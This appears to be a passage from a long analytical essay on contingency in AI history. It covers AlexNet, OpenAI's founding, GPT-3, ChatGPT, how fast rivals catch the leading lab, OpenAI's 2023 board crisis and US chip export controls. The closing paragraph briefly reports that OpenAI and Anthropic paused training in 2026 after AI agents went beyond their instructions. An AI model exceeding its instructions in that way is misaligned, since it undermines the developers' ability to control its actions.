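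Fishman and Hancox-Li describe how this makes it harder to switch approaches. Researchers have spent years building software for neural networks and learning which settings work, so anyone who tries a very different approach has worse tools, weaker intuitions and a smaller audience. They present no new data, but argue that each year of work on the leading approach makes the next year of work on it easier, and that only a similar investment in the alternatives could show whether they are better.

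In her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best one. Klinger and colleagues apply this to neural networks, whose main ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s but didn't succeed until there were large datasets and graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite spiking networks as an idea that lost out. These networks, whose artificial neurons respond only when their inputs change, use much less energy, but they run poorly on standard chips and have never had many followers.

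The transformer benefited from luck in this sense too, because self-attention consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which graphics chips do very well. If the standard chip had handled long sequences of small steps quickly instead, recurrent networks would have been harder to beat. But Google's researchers knew which chips they had and wanted a design that would use them fully. Their choice was a sensible response to an accident in the earlier history of chips, as Sholes's keyboard was to clashing typebars.

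### Has AI research narrowed?

If lock-in is occurring, research should concentrate on fewer ideas over time. Klinger and colleagues tested this with 1.84 million papers posted on the public repository arXiv by August 2020. They picked out the AI papers by category and vocabulary, and used a statistical method to sort their abstracts into 557 usable topics. They measured diversity by how evenly papers were spread across topics, by how different the topics were from one another, and by a combination of both.

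Diversity rose strongly after 2012 on two of the measures and stopped rising in 2017. The measure based only on differences between topics rose and levelled off earlier. The pattern was similar with another sorting method and with the same number of papers from each year. "Stagnation" describes these results better than the "narrowing" in the paper's title, though a few versions of the analysis showed a decline.

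They also found that companies covered a narrower range of topics than other institutions. This held on every measure when they repeatedly compared samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015. When they compared 188 individual organisations, companies were narrower on eight of nine measures, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. Some of the narrowest organisations were leading universities, including MIT and Stanford.

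The data can't support attributing this change to the transformer, although the date, 2017, fits. Most of the topics concern applications and general techniques, and companies concentrated on recurrent networks, among other topics. The papers also end more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so they don't show how research changed after that.

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace the concentration to an earlier change in how the field judges its work. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and used keywords to track five approaches to AI in 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. In the late 1980s, after years of disappointing results, the American defence research agency DARPA began to favour projects with measurable goals. Researchers increasingly competed on benchmarks that measured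 only accuracy.

Benchmarks let anyone with a better method prove it quickly, but they leave out qualities such as how easy a system is to understand or how much energy it uses. Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, took over because it could make the most of growing data and compute, rather than through any major intellectual advance. Its success on benchmarks then crowded out nearly all its competitors. The papers they analyzed end a year after the transformer's publication, so this is evidence about neural networks in general. The field may already have narrowed before the transformer appeared.

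### Merit or feedback?

Feedback can't easily explain why the transformer won in the first place. In 2017 it had no followers, while researchers had used LSTMs for two decades and had written software and collected advice for them. On Arthur's model, newcomers should have kept choosing the LSTM because it had the lead. Researchers switched within about two years because the transformer gave better translations for a fraction of the compute. Benchmarks helped by making the difference visible, much as clear payoffs helped Hossain and Morgan's players leave the worse platform.

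Feedback better explains why the transformer has stayed ahead. A rival now has to beat a design that thousands of engineers have improved, on chips built with transformers in mind. Comparing the two designs with the same data and compute removes some of this advantage, but the rival still lacks nine years of improvements. A new design that comes close to the transformer under those conditions might have done better with equal investment, but we can't tell how much better. The same problem arose with gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors.

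The strength of the lock-in depends on how large an advantage a rival design offers. A design that saved 10% of training compute would be equivalent to about 27 days of growth in compute, which might not justify the work of rewriting software and retraining staff. A tenfold gain would be equivalent to 1.6 years of growth, and a company that ignored it would risk falling behind competitors that used it. A rival that much better could probably displace the transformer as the transformer displaced the LSTM, provided its advantage appeared in experiments small enough that somebody would try them.

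## AI's turning points reconstructed: AlexNet, OpenAI and ChatGPT

The importance of the transformer paper depended largely on who else was close to the idea in 2017. The same reasoning applies to four other events that people often call turning points: the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, the founding of OpenAI in 2015, its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022. For each event, we can ask what it required, who else was closest to doing the same thing and when, how much later it would have happened otherwise, and what would have been different besides the date.

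The time the nearest rival took to catch up is only a rough measure of how long the advance would have been delayed without the event, since rivals may copy the winner or give up. Projects already under way before the event are therefore the best guide to the shortest plausible delay. To find the longest plausible delay, one can assume that all those projects failed and estimate when the work would have become cheap or obvious enough for somebody else to try.

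### AlexNet

In October 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a student at the University of Toronto, presented a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far better than any earlier program. In an annual competition, one of its five best guesses was correct for 85% of the test images, ten percentage points more than the previous year's winner had achieved. Krizhevsky had built it with another student, Ilya Sutskever, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton.

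AlexNet's design was about 20 years old. Yann LeCun had developed convolutional networks to read handwritten digits, and according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, AlexNet differed from them in little besides size. A network he described in 1998 had 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had 60 million. In the 1990s LeCun had neither a chip fast enough to train such a large network nor enough labelled photographs, and the people who later supplied both were not thinking about neural networks.

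Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, started collecting photographs for ImageNet in 2007. The dataset eventually had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. A mentor told her she had taken the idea too far. She planned to hire undergraduates to label the images until she and a student calculated that it would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to two years. ImageNet attracted little attention when she published it in 2009, so she used part of it for an annual competition. Eleven teams entered in 2010 and fewer in 2011. Neither year's winner improved much on earlier work, and Li began to wonder whether the project had failed.

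The chips came from Nvidia, which designed them for video games. In 2006 it announced CUDA, a platform that lets programmers use graphics chips for other calculations. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped that scientists would use CUDA for tasks such as weather simulation. Investors disliked the expense, and by the end of 2008, during the financial crisis, Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70%. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. Hinton's group used CUDA in 2009 to recognise speech. Hinton told a conference of a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards. He then asked the company for a free one, and it refused.

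When an event needs several independent ingredients, its date can depend on luck even if the event is likely. Suppose that the right network, the images and the chips each had a 50% chance of being ready by 2012 and a 90% chance of being ready by 2015. The chance that all three were ready would be 12.5% by 2012 and about 73% by 2015.

Understanding AI concludes that AlexNet would have been impossible without ImageNet and CUDA. That is probably true of AlexNet itself, but researchers had substitutes for both. In 2006 a group at Microsoft trained a convolutional network on a graphics chip without CUDA, about four times as fast as on an ordinary processor. In June 2012 Google researchers described a large network trained on 10 million still images from YouTube, using 16,000 ordinary processor cores. So a rich company could have managed without graphics chips, and it could have paid people to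 label its own photographs.

Dan Cireșan and colleagues, who worked with Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano, Switzerland, were closest to doing the same thing. They were training neural networks on graphics chips by 2010. In August 2011, more than a year before Krizhevsky's talk, one of their convolutional networks won a contest to recognise German traffic signs and made fewer mistakes than human volunteers. By the middle of 2012 they had published strong results on several other image datasets. They had not entered the ImageNet competition, but cost would hardly have stopped them, since Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in less than a week on two gaming cards.

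Without AlexNet, a similar network could plausibly have won the 2013 competition, one year later. A convincing result on another dataset might have taken only six months. The delay could have reached two years if Li's competition had kept losing entrants, because researchers would then have had no shared test on which a large network clearly won. A much longer delay seems unlikely, because neural networks were already beating older methods at speech recognition, and Microsoft, IBM and Google were working on them for that reason.

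In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the pseudonymous writer gwern gives a more general reason to expect a short delay. Neural networks do worst relative to other methods when computing power is scarce, because researchers can then get better results by building their own knowledge into a program. The networks look useless, so few people work on them, and researchers don't notice that computers are becoming fast enough. Eventually one graphics chip is enough for a small group to experiment until something works. He thinks that discovering the main ideas earlier would have changed little, since nobody could have shown their value.

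His argument is persuasive about ideas, but it allows chance a larger role in funding. He also says that researchers with the right techniques could have produced impressive results years earlier on existing supercomputers. They lacked those techniques because finding them took many failed attempts, which nobody would pay to run on a supercomputer. A patient and wealthy sponsor might therefore have brought the breakthrough forward by more time than it would have been delayed without AlexNet.

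AlexNet had clearer effects on who employed the leading researchers. Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his students had formed, and Nvidia's chips became the standard for training neural networks. If the Lugano group had persuaded the field first, companies might have competed for different researchers, and Sutskever might not have worked at Google or co-founded OpenAI.

### The founding of OpenAI

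OpenAI began partly as a reaction to DeepMind, a laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded in London in 2010. DeepMind aimed to build general AI, meaning systems that can handle most kinds of intellectual work. Google bought it in January 2014. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, had tried to arrange a rival purchase because he didn't trust Google with the technology. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

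The two men announced OpenAI that December as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, but it received far less. OpenAI later said that Musk had given under $45 million and other donors more than $90 million. The founders also needed researchers who would leave well-paid jobs, such as Sutskever, who came from Google. Greg Brockman had left his job as chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe that year, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, and he did much of the recruiting.

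OpenAI's founding could easily have failed. It needed a few people who shared an unusual worry, a donor who had a personal quarrel with Google's leaders, and a researcher of Sutskever's standing who was willing to leave Google despite its attempts to keep him. Nobody else seems to have been about to start a similar nonprofit on the same scale. In Beatty's terms, the event was contingent *per se*. Whether later developments were contingent *upon* it is harder to establish, because by 2015 Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already funding similar research in their own neural network laboratories.

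OpenAI's founders had no plan for language models that another laboratory could have carried out. TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of an interview with another co-founder, describes early OpenAI as an informal collection of projects, each with one to three people following their own taste. One of the larger efforts, Universe, tried to train AI on video games and websites and failed at the time. The work that led to GPT came from Alec Radford, who had joined from a small start-up in Boston and had no doctorate. Google might well never have hired him, or he might have worked on something else there.

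Without OpenAI, the work its staff went on to do, chiefly large language models, would therefore have been delayed. Many of them would have worked at other laboratories, and Google had the transformer, so the delay could have been under a year. If it took a group like OpenAI's to believe that larger models were worth paying for, the delay could have been about three years. By then, the same training run would have cost a fraction as much, and a company would have needed far less conviction to try it.

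OpenAI also influenced how laboratories are organised and what they publish. In 2019 it delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2 because of possible misuse, which started a lasting argument about whether developers should withhold models. That year it also created a profit-making arm under the nonprofit's control and accepted a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. By contrast, a language-model project inside Google would have answered to Google's managers from the start.

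Some of OpenAI's staff also later founded a competitor, Anthropic. Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with his future co-founders. He said they had been among the first to recognise how much models would improve as they got larger. The group also wanted to give more weight to safety. By June 2026 Anthropic's best model led Epoch AI's index, so a split among a few colleagues had affected which company was ahead.

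DeepMind's sale helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and dissatisfaction with OpenAI helped lead to the founding of Anthropic. In both cases, people who feared a dangerous race added a competitor to it. If one laboratory had never existed, the others probably would not have worked at the same pace. Without Anthropic, for example, OpenAI would have had more researchers but less reason to hurry.

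### GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.15 × 10^23 operations (6 × parameters × tokens). It could often do a new task, such as translating a sentence or answering trivia questions, from only a few examples in its prompt, without separate training for that task.

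GPT-3 required the transformer, a large collection of text from the web, many chips and someone willing to pay for the training run. Outside estimates put the computing cost at around $5 million, or about 0.02% of the $27.6 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent on research and development in 2020. Several companies could have afforded the run, but people disagree about whether any of them would have chosen to do it.

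In a 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gwern argued that OpenAI was making a start-up's bet on a belief that richer laboratories didn't share. DeepMind and Google's other AI researchers had more money and staff, but they expected progress to require new ideas as well as larger models. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao argues that OpenAI's leaders chose to commit to scaling, that their success led the rest of the industry to follow, and that AI could have developed in ways that use fewer resources.

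But other companies were already training larger models. Nvidia announced one with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, Google followed in October with T5, which had 11 billion, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020. A month after GPT-3, Google described a translation system with 600 billion parameters, although it used only a small part of them for each token and took just four days to train. Google must have started that project before OpenAI announced GPT-3.

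These models give two rough estimates of the delay. The first uses parameter counts. The largest model grew about 11-fold, from 1.5 billion parameters to 17 billion, between GPT-2 in February 2019 and Microsoft's model a year later. At that rate, someone would have reached 175 billion around the end of January 2021, eight months after GPT-3. The second uses training compute. T5 took about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, slightly more than a tenth of GPT-3's total. If the compute used in the largest runs had grown 4.1-fold annually from T5 onward, someone would have matched GPT-3 about 1.6 years after T5, in May 2021, a year later than OpenAI did.

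Both calculations assume that rivals would have kept building larger models without OpenAI's example. That is uncertain, because GPT-2 had encouraged them to do so. Nvidia's model, for example, was essentially a larger GPT-2. DeepMind dates its 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, to December 2020, only seven months after GPT-3. Another laboratory could therefore build such a model quickly once it wanted to, but without OpenAI's example DeepMind might not have wanted to at that time.

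A defensible estimate is that losing GPT-3 alone would have delayed AI development by eight months to two years. Hao and gwern are probably right that somebody had to choose to scale. But by early 2020 at least three companies could easily afford to, and each new model had been larger than the last, so the decision didn't have to come from OpenAI. In 2017 or 2018, when far fewer people believed in scaling, the decision depended much more on OpenAI's staff.

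A rival might also have built a model of the same size without learning the same lesson from it. Google's 600-billion-parameter system only translated text, and a team that wanted better translations might not have looked for GPT-3's most influential feature, its ability to pick up a task from a few examples. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 over the internet and kept the model private, a practice that most of its leading rivals later adopted. Google would have had less need to sell access, since it could have used a similar model in its search engine.

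### ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website, and more than a million people signed up within five days. John Schulman, who led the project, told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2024 interview, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that OpenAI had finished training the underlying model, GPT-3.5, at the beginning of 2022. The company spent most of that year turning the model into a conversational assistant, which it tested on friends and family.

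ChatGPT could easily have come out later, or not at all in that form. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and its staff were so impressed by early versions that, according to Schulman, they forgot about chat for a while. If OpenAI had waited to release ChatGPT until GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, ChatGPT would have appeared three and a half months later than it did.

OpenAI had trained GPT-4 three months before it released ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model, so ChatGPT can't have brought forward the arrival of GPT-4's level of capability. It could affect only models trained later, mainly by changing how much money and effort developers put into them.

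Several organisations had similar products. Google had described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and its successor, LaMDA, in 2021. Schulman thought these were good at conversation but suited mostly to fun, such as playing a character, and less useful for work like rewriting code. DeepMind published a paper on its chatbot Sparrow in September 2022. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it didn't want to start a race. Two former Google researchers opened Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, to the public that September.

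Schulman told Patel that someone outside OpenAI could have come fairly close to making ChatGPT by adapting the company's existing models, if GPT-3.5 had been available for this, but only with several rounds of training in which people corrected the model's answers. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released a model that followed instructions. Schulman thought that adding a chat interface to it would have given something similar, though that model was worse at recognising its own limitations.

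Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2025 that without ChatGPT his company would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later. According to NDTV, he explained that Google's chatbot still had many problems and that people would not have accepted such a product from Google. He had an obvious reason to make the gap sound small. Google did open its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, but it was rushing to respond. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports that managers had declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI.

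Google's caution was reasonable. When it showed Bard to the press in February 2023, an advertisement contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Without pressure from a competitor, Google might have held its chatbot back for a year or more. If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT when it did, a widely used chatbot from some company would plausibly have appeared three months to a year later. The shorter delay assumes that OpenAI would have released one with GPT-4, and the longer one assumes that a smaller company would have released one first.

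It is harder to estimate how much ChatGPT sped up later research. After its release, far more money went into AI chips and into generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centres rose from $3.6 billion at the start of 2023 to $18.4 billion a year later. Private investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Total private investment in AI fell slightly that year, so some of the investment in generative AI had moved from other kinds of AI.

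In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an online discussion from early 2023, one contributor guessed that ChatGPT had added the equivalent of $10 billion of investment by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Another replied that ChatGPT had this effect because people greatly underestimated language models, and that they would have realized their mistake soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. On this view, most of the $10 billion would have arrived a few months later without ChatGPT.

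A later reply in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimates that if ChatGPT raised total investment in AI by 2% to 5%, it might have brought general AI forward by one or two weeks. A calculation from the growth of training compute gives a similar result. At 4.1-fold growth a year, compute increases by 2% in about five days and by 5% in about 13.

This calculation treats ChatGPT as a single extra payment, but ChatGPT may have started the investment boom early. If the boom would otherwise have begun four months later, everything that depended on it could also have come up to four months later, far more than two weeks. The true effect was probably smaller than four months, because researchers already had GPT-4 and kept improving their methods. A range of one week to six months covers both ways of estimating the delay, and most of that range is shorter than the delay in the chatbot itself.

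ChatGPT's timing probably mattered most for OpenAI's position and for politics. Hundreds of millions of people came to know OpenAI's product before its larger rivals offered one. Governments also reacted quickly. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in the spring of 2023, and the European Parliament added rules for large general-purpose models to a draft AI law that year. A chatbot that Google spread gradually through its existing products might not have alarmed officials as much.

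### "Somebody else would have"

People who took part in these events often say they were replaceable. Fortune (2023) reported that when Hinton left Google in 2023 and spoke about the dangers of AI, he said he regretted his life's work but consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". A commenter in the online discussion *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* objected that Hinton was one of the few people who couldn't say this.

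Hinton's excuse, that someone else would have done the work if he hadn't, fits some of his contributions better than others. Cireșan's group was also running neural networks on graphics chips, and was close behind him or in some respects ahead. In 1986, Hinton and two colleagues popularised backpropagation, the usual method of training networks with many layers, but they weren't the first to discover it. His persistence is harder to replace. He kept working on neural networks through decades when most researchers had given up on them, and he taught or supervised LeCun, Krizhevsky and Sutskever. If he had changed subject in the 1990s, fewer people might have been ready to use ImageNet when it appeared.

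In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. He argues that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would continue.

Amodei's claim about other companies is plausible for 2026, when several developers have models of similar strength. That doesn't show it was also true in 2015 or 2019, when few people wanted to build very large language models and he was one of them. Nobody could test the claim about the transistor, because it gives no date.

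Amodei also has an incentive to make this argument. He runs a company that builds the technology he warns about, and that work would be harder to justify if stopping it made a large difference. This doesn't make him wrong, but his testimony is weaker evidence than a record of what rivals were doing. Participants who want credit have the opposite incentive, to say that nobody else would have succeeded.

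Each AI developer may be right that it could be replaced, even if the group could not be. Suppose five companies are equally advanced, and losing any one of them would delay AI by a month. Each can truthfully say that it makes little difference, but if all five stopped, the delay might be many years. Each company's claim depends on the other four continuing, so the five claims together are not evidence that AI was inevitable.

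People who believe that advanced AI is inevitable can also help to make it so. Altman proposed OpenAI because he thought somebody would build advanced AI anyway. If he had thought that people could prevent it, he might have tried to persuade governments to do so instead, and there would have been one fewer laboratory.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei compares AI's progress to a bus that people can steer but not stop. He treats the arrival of capable AI as inevitable, but writes that people can change the order in which things are built, how they are used and how they reach the public.

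Schulman's account suggests that AI could have developed faster. According to TeamDay, he said in a later interview that a few people with full hindsight could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. TeamDay infers that people lacked knowledge and conviction, not computing power.

The hardware of the time supports his claim, if the few people had a large budget. Nvidia's best chip in 2018 could do perhaps 40 trillion operations a second in practice, or about 1.3 × 10^21 in a year. A thousand of these chips could have trained GPT-3 in three months. The people would also have needed to know which data to use and how to turn the finished model into an assistant, without the experiments that taught everyone else these things.

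Schulman's and gwern's accounts of whether ideas or computing power held AI back are compatible, though they may seem to conflict. Researchers usually acquire what Schulman calls hindsight by running many experiments, which they can afford only when computing power is cheap. The hardware for a given result therefore exists some years before anyone knows how to achieve it. During those years, a lucky guess or a stubborn group can bring the result forward considerably. OpenAI's early commitment to language models probably did this, whereas by late 2022 several groups had both the computing power and the knowledge to make a chatbot.

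### The four events by outcome level

The four delays can't simply be added together, because the delay from losing OpenAI already includes its later models. Delays can also shrink over time, as the delay from a late transformer might have. If AlexNet had come a year later, researchers would have started with the faster graphics chips that gamers were buying by then, and might have made up several months by 2020.

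The table separates what the record documents from judgements about what would have happened otherwise.

| Event | Timing | Technical method | Leading developer | Rules and norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Documented: another group had won image contests with similar networks by 2011. Judgement: a delay of six months to two years. | Documented: the field adopted neural networks trained on Nvidia's chips. Judgement: it would have done so anyway. | Documented: Google bought the winners' company. Judgement: other researchers might have become the most sought after. | Judgement: little direct effect. |
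| Founding of OpenAI, 2015 | Documented: large companies already had AI laboratories. Judgement: large language models up to three years later. | Judgement: less early work on text prediction. | Documented: OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its former staff founded Anthropic. Judgement: Google would probably have led. | Documented: a nonprofit controlled the company, and it delayed the full release of GPT-2. Judgement: a weaker early debate about withholding models. |
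| GPT-3, 2020 | Documented: three other companies had trained models with 8 to 17 billion parameters. Judgement: a delay of eight months to two years. | Judgement: similar size, but perhaps a later discovery that models learn from examples in a prompt. | Judgement: a smaller lead for OpenAI. | Documented: OpenAI sold access and kept the model private. Judgement: others would probably have done this later. |
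| ChatGPT, 2022 | Documented: OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, and rivals had chatbots. Judgement: a popular chatbot three months to a year later, and later models a week to six months later. | Judgement: almost no change. | Documented: OpenAI gained a huge audience before Google opened Bard. Judgement: a much closer contest for users. | Documented: regulators responded within months. Judgement: later and perhaps milder rules. |

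## What happened when AI laboratories were disrupted, 2023 to 2026

Since late 2023, several events have disrupted leading AI developers while researchers were already measuring AI capabilities. OpenAI nearly lost its staff in a dispute with its board, the United States restricted chip sales to China, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their own training. These are natural experiments, like the bombing of Japan's cities but far milder. For each, we can ask what stopped, what rivals did, and whether the pace of progress changed.

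### How soon rivals catch up with the leader

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but OpenAI often replaced its own model. In the scores Epoch AI collected in September 2026, only nine of the 17 changes put a different company in the lead. OpenAI led for 668 of the 831 days (80%) between 29 February 2024 and 9 June 2026, while Google's two leads lasted 16 and 23 days. Epoch also counts a change of leader whenever a model beats the top score, even by less than the margin of error.

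The time a rival needs to match a score is a better guide to how replaceable the leader is. Rivals took just under four months on average to match the records OpenAI has set since September 2024. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated a similar lag for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each day from January to late May 2026, they looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model.

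To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the scores from many random samples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This lenient rule gives an average lag of four months. The lag is six months if the best estimate of the open model's score has to be higher.

Other measures give different lags, even for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. In Epoch's September data, a closed model had first reached GLM-5.2's score about seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

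Edwards and Emberson think their figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on public scores. Closed companies also don't always release their best models, so part of their lead can be missing from the public record.

Losing one laboratory would delay AI development only briefly if its rivals were close behind and kept up their pace. If the leader disappeared and a follower was four months behind, the follower would reach each later level of capability four months after the leader would have.

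But a follower that copies the leader may slow down when it has nobody left to copy. Suppose it is *L* months behind and would progress at a fraction *r* of the leader's pace on its own. It would then need (*L* + *x*)/*r* months to reach the level the leader would have reached in *x* months. With a four-month lag, it would reach the level the leader would have reached in a year four months late if *r* is 1, eight months late if *r* is 0.8, and 20 months late if *r* is 0.5. Nobody has measured *r*, so the leader's replaceability can't be inferred from the lags alone.

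### OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire both men and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and within five days OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back under a mostly new board.

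Epoch's scores show no clear effect from the crisis at OpenAI. GPT-4 had led for eight months before it and stayed ahead for another three. An improved version that OpenAI announced on 6 November scored about the same as the original, so OpenAI's progress on this measure had stalled before the crisis.

The crisis might have prolonged the stall. Claude 3 Opus had only a very narrow lead, and OpenAI regained first place 40 days later with a model that scored 1.1 points higher. If OpenAI had released that model before the end of February, Anthropic would not have led that spring. Five days of turmoil probably didn't cause a 40-day delay, though the distraction may have outlasted the dispute.

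A mass resignation would have been a better test, but even that might not have destroyed much capability, because the staff would probably have gone to Microsoft together. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology. As with the residents of Hiroshima, each person's decision depended on where they expected the others to go. Altman's return was easier to predict than his dismissal, partly because the staff had a financial reason to want the company restored. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued it at about $86 billion.

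The crisis probably had more effect on who controls AI companies. During those five days the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, another leading developer, as Ilya Sutskever later confirmed in a deposition. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had briefly replaced Altman, left in September 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab. In July 2026 the better of its first two models scored 150.2 on Epoch's index, about what GPT-5 had scored 11 months earlier. Both founders left OpenAI many months after the crisis and may have had other reasons, but the crisis plausibly helped create two new competitors.

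### How rivals reproduced OpenAI's reasoning models

OpenAI kept most of the method behind its o1 reasoning models secret and hid their full written reasoning from users, but it announced that the models improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released previews of similar models by the end of November 2024, within 11 weeks of o1-preview. DeepSeek released its finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025 and published its parameters and a description of its training.

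On Epoch's index, R1 scored 139.7, about four points more than o1-preview had scored four months earlier. It was three points behind the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a test of unusual machine-learning problems, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it did not fully catch up with closed models.

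By contrast, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. One likely reason is that few companies in 2023 could afford to train such a model, which Epoch estimates took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek trained R1 by adding reinforcement learning to its existing V3 model. Epoch estimates that a later version of R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 operations, only about a fifth more than V3. Rivals can copy a method quickly if they already have a suitable model and need little extra compute.

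R1 is an ambiguous case of replaceability because DeepSeek knew OpenAI had already succeeded, and a research group will spend more on an approach when it knows the approach can work. OpenAI also said it had evidence of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's training data from the web might have included some of their output.

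DeepSeek's earlier work is better evidence that it could have developed a reasoning model without OpenAI's example. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning method it later used for R1. The method has a model answer the same question several times and rewards the answers that score above the group's average. DeepSeek had used it to improve a model's mathematics, so part of the work that led to R1 was under way before OpenAI showed what longer reasoning could do.

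Without o1, someone would therefore probably have released a strong reasoning model within about a year. The delay would probably have been longer than the four months DeepSeek took to release R1 after o1, because DeepSeek had OpenAI's example to follow.

R1 also shocked investors, who wondered whether AI would need fewer chips than they had expected. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. The largest American technology companies still increased their spending on data centres that year, so the panic did not interrupt the growth in compute.

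### American controls on chip exports

The longest disruption began in October 2022, when the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the rules, mainly by slowing the connections between chips, but officials restricted it too a year later. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

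The table compares the best Chinese models with the record, using Epoch's September 2026 scores. The lag is the time since any model had first scored at least as high.

| Date | Best Chinese model | Its score | Record at the time | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 1 month |
| July 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking | 144.8 | 147.5 | 3 months |
| January 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 155.1 | 6 months |
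| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 4 months |

Chinese developers have stayed within about half a year of the record despite the controls. The lag was longer in 2026 than in early 2025, which might mean the controls had begun to matter more. But the scores are uncertain, and American companies were also spending more.

These figures can't show how well Chinese developers would have done with unrestricted access. If the controls had cut their compute to a fifth and nothing had made up for the loss, they would have lost about 14 months at the usual growth rate. The observed lag is shorter, so either the controls cut compute by less than that or something made up for the loss. Chinese companies stockpiled chips, rented others abroad and got some through smugglers. They also developed more efficient methods and learned from American models. Epoch has few reliable scores from before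 2023, so nobody can use the index to compare the lag before and after the controls began.

The export controls may have a more lasting effect on who makes the chips. In April 2025 the US government blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, and in July it reversed the decision. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly to support domestic chip makers. Some of Nvidia's Chinese customers might not return, because years of restricted supply have given Huawei and other Chinese firms time to improve their own chips and software.

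The rules also depended on individual decisions. The US government changed direction several times while trends in chips and AI stayed much the same, and a different president or commerce secretary might have set different limits.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both cut back some of their work after AI agents went beyond their instructions. In August, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to external cybersecurity evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training tasks.

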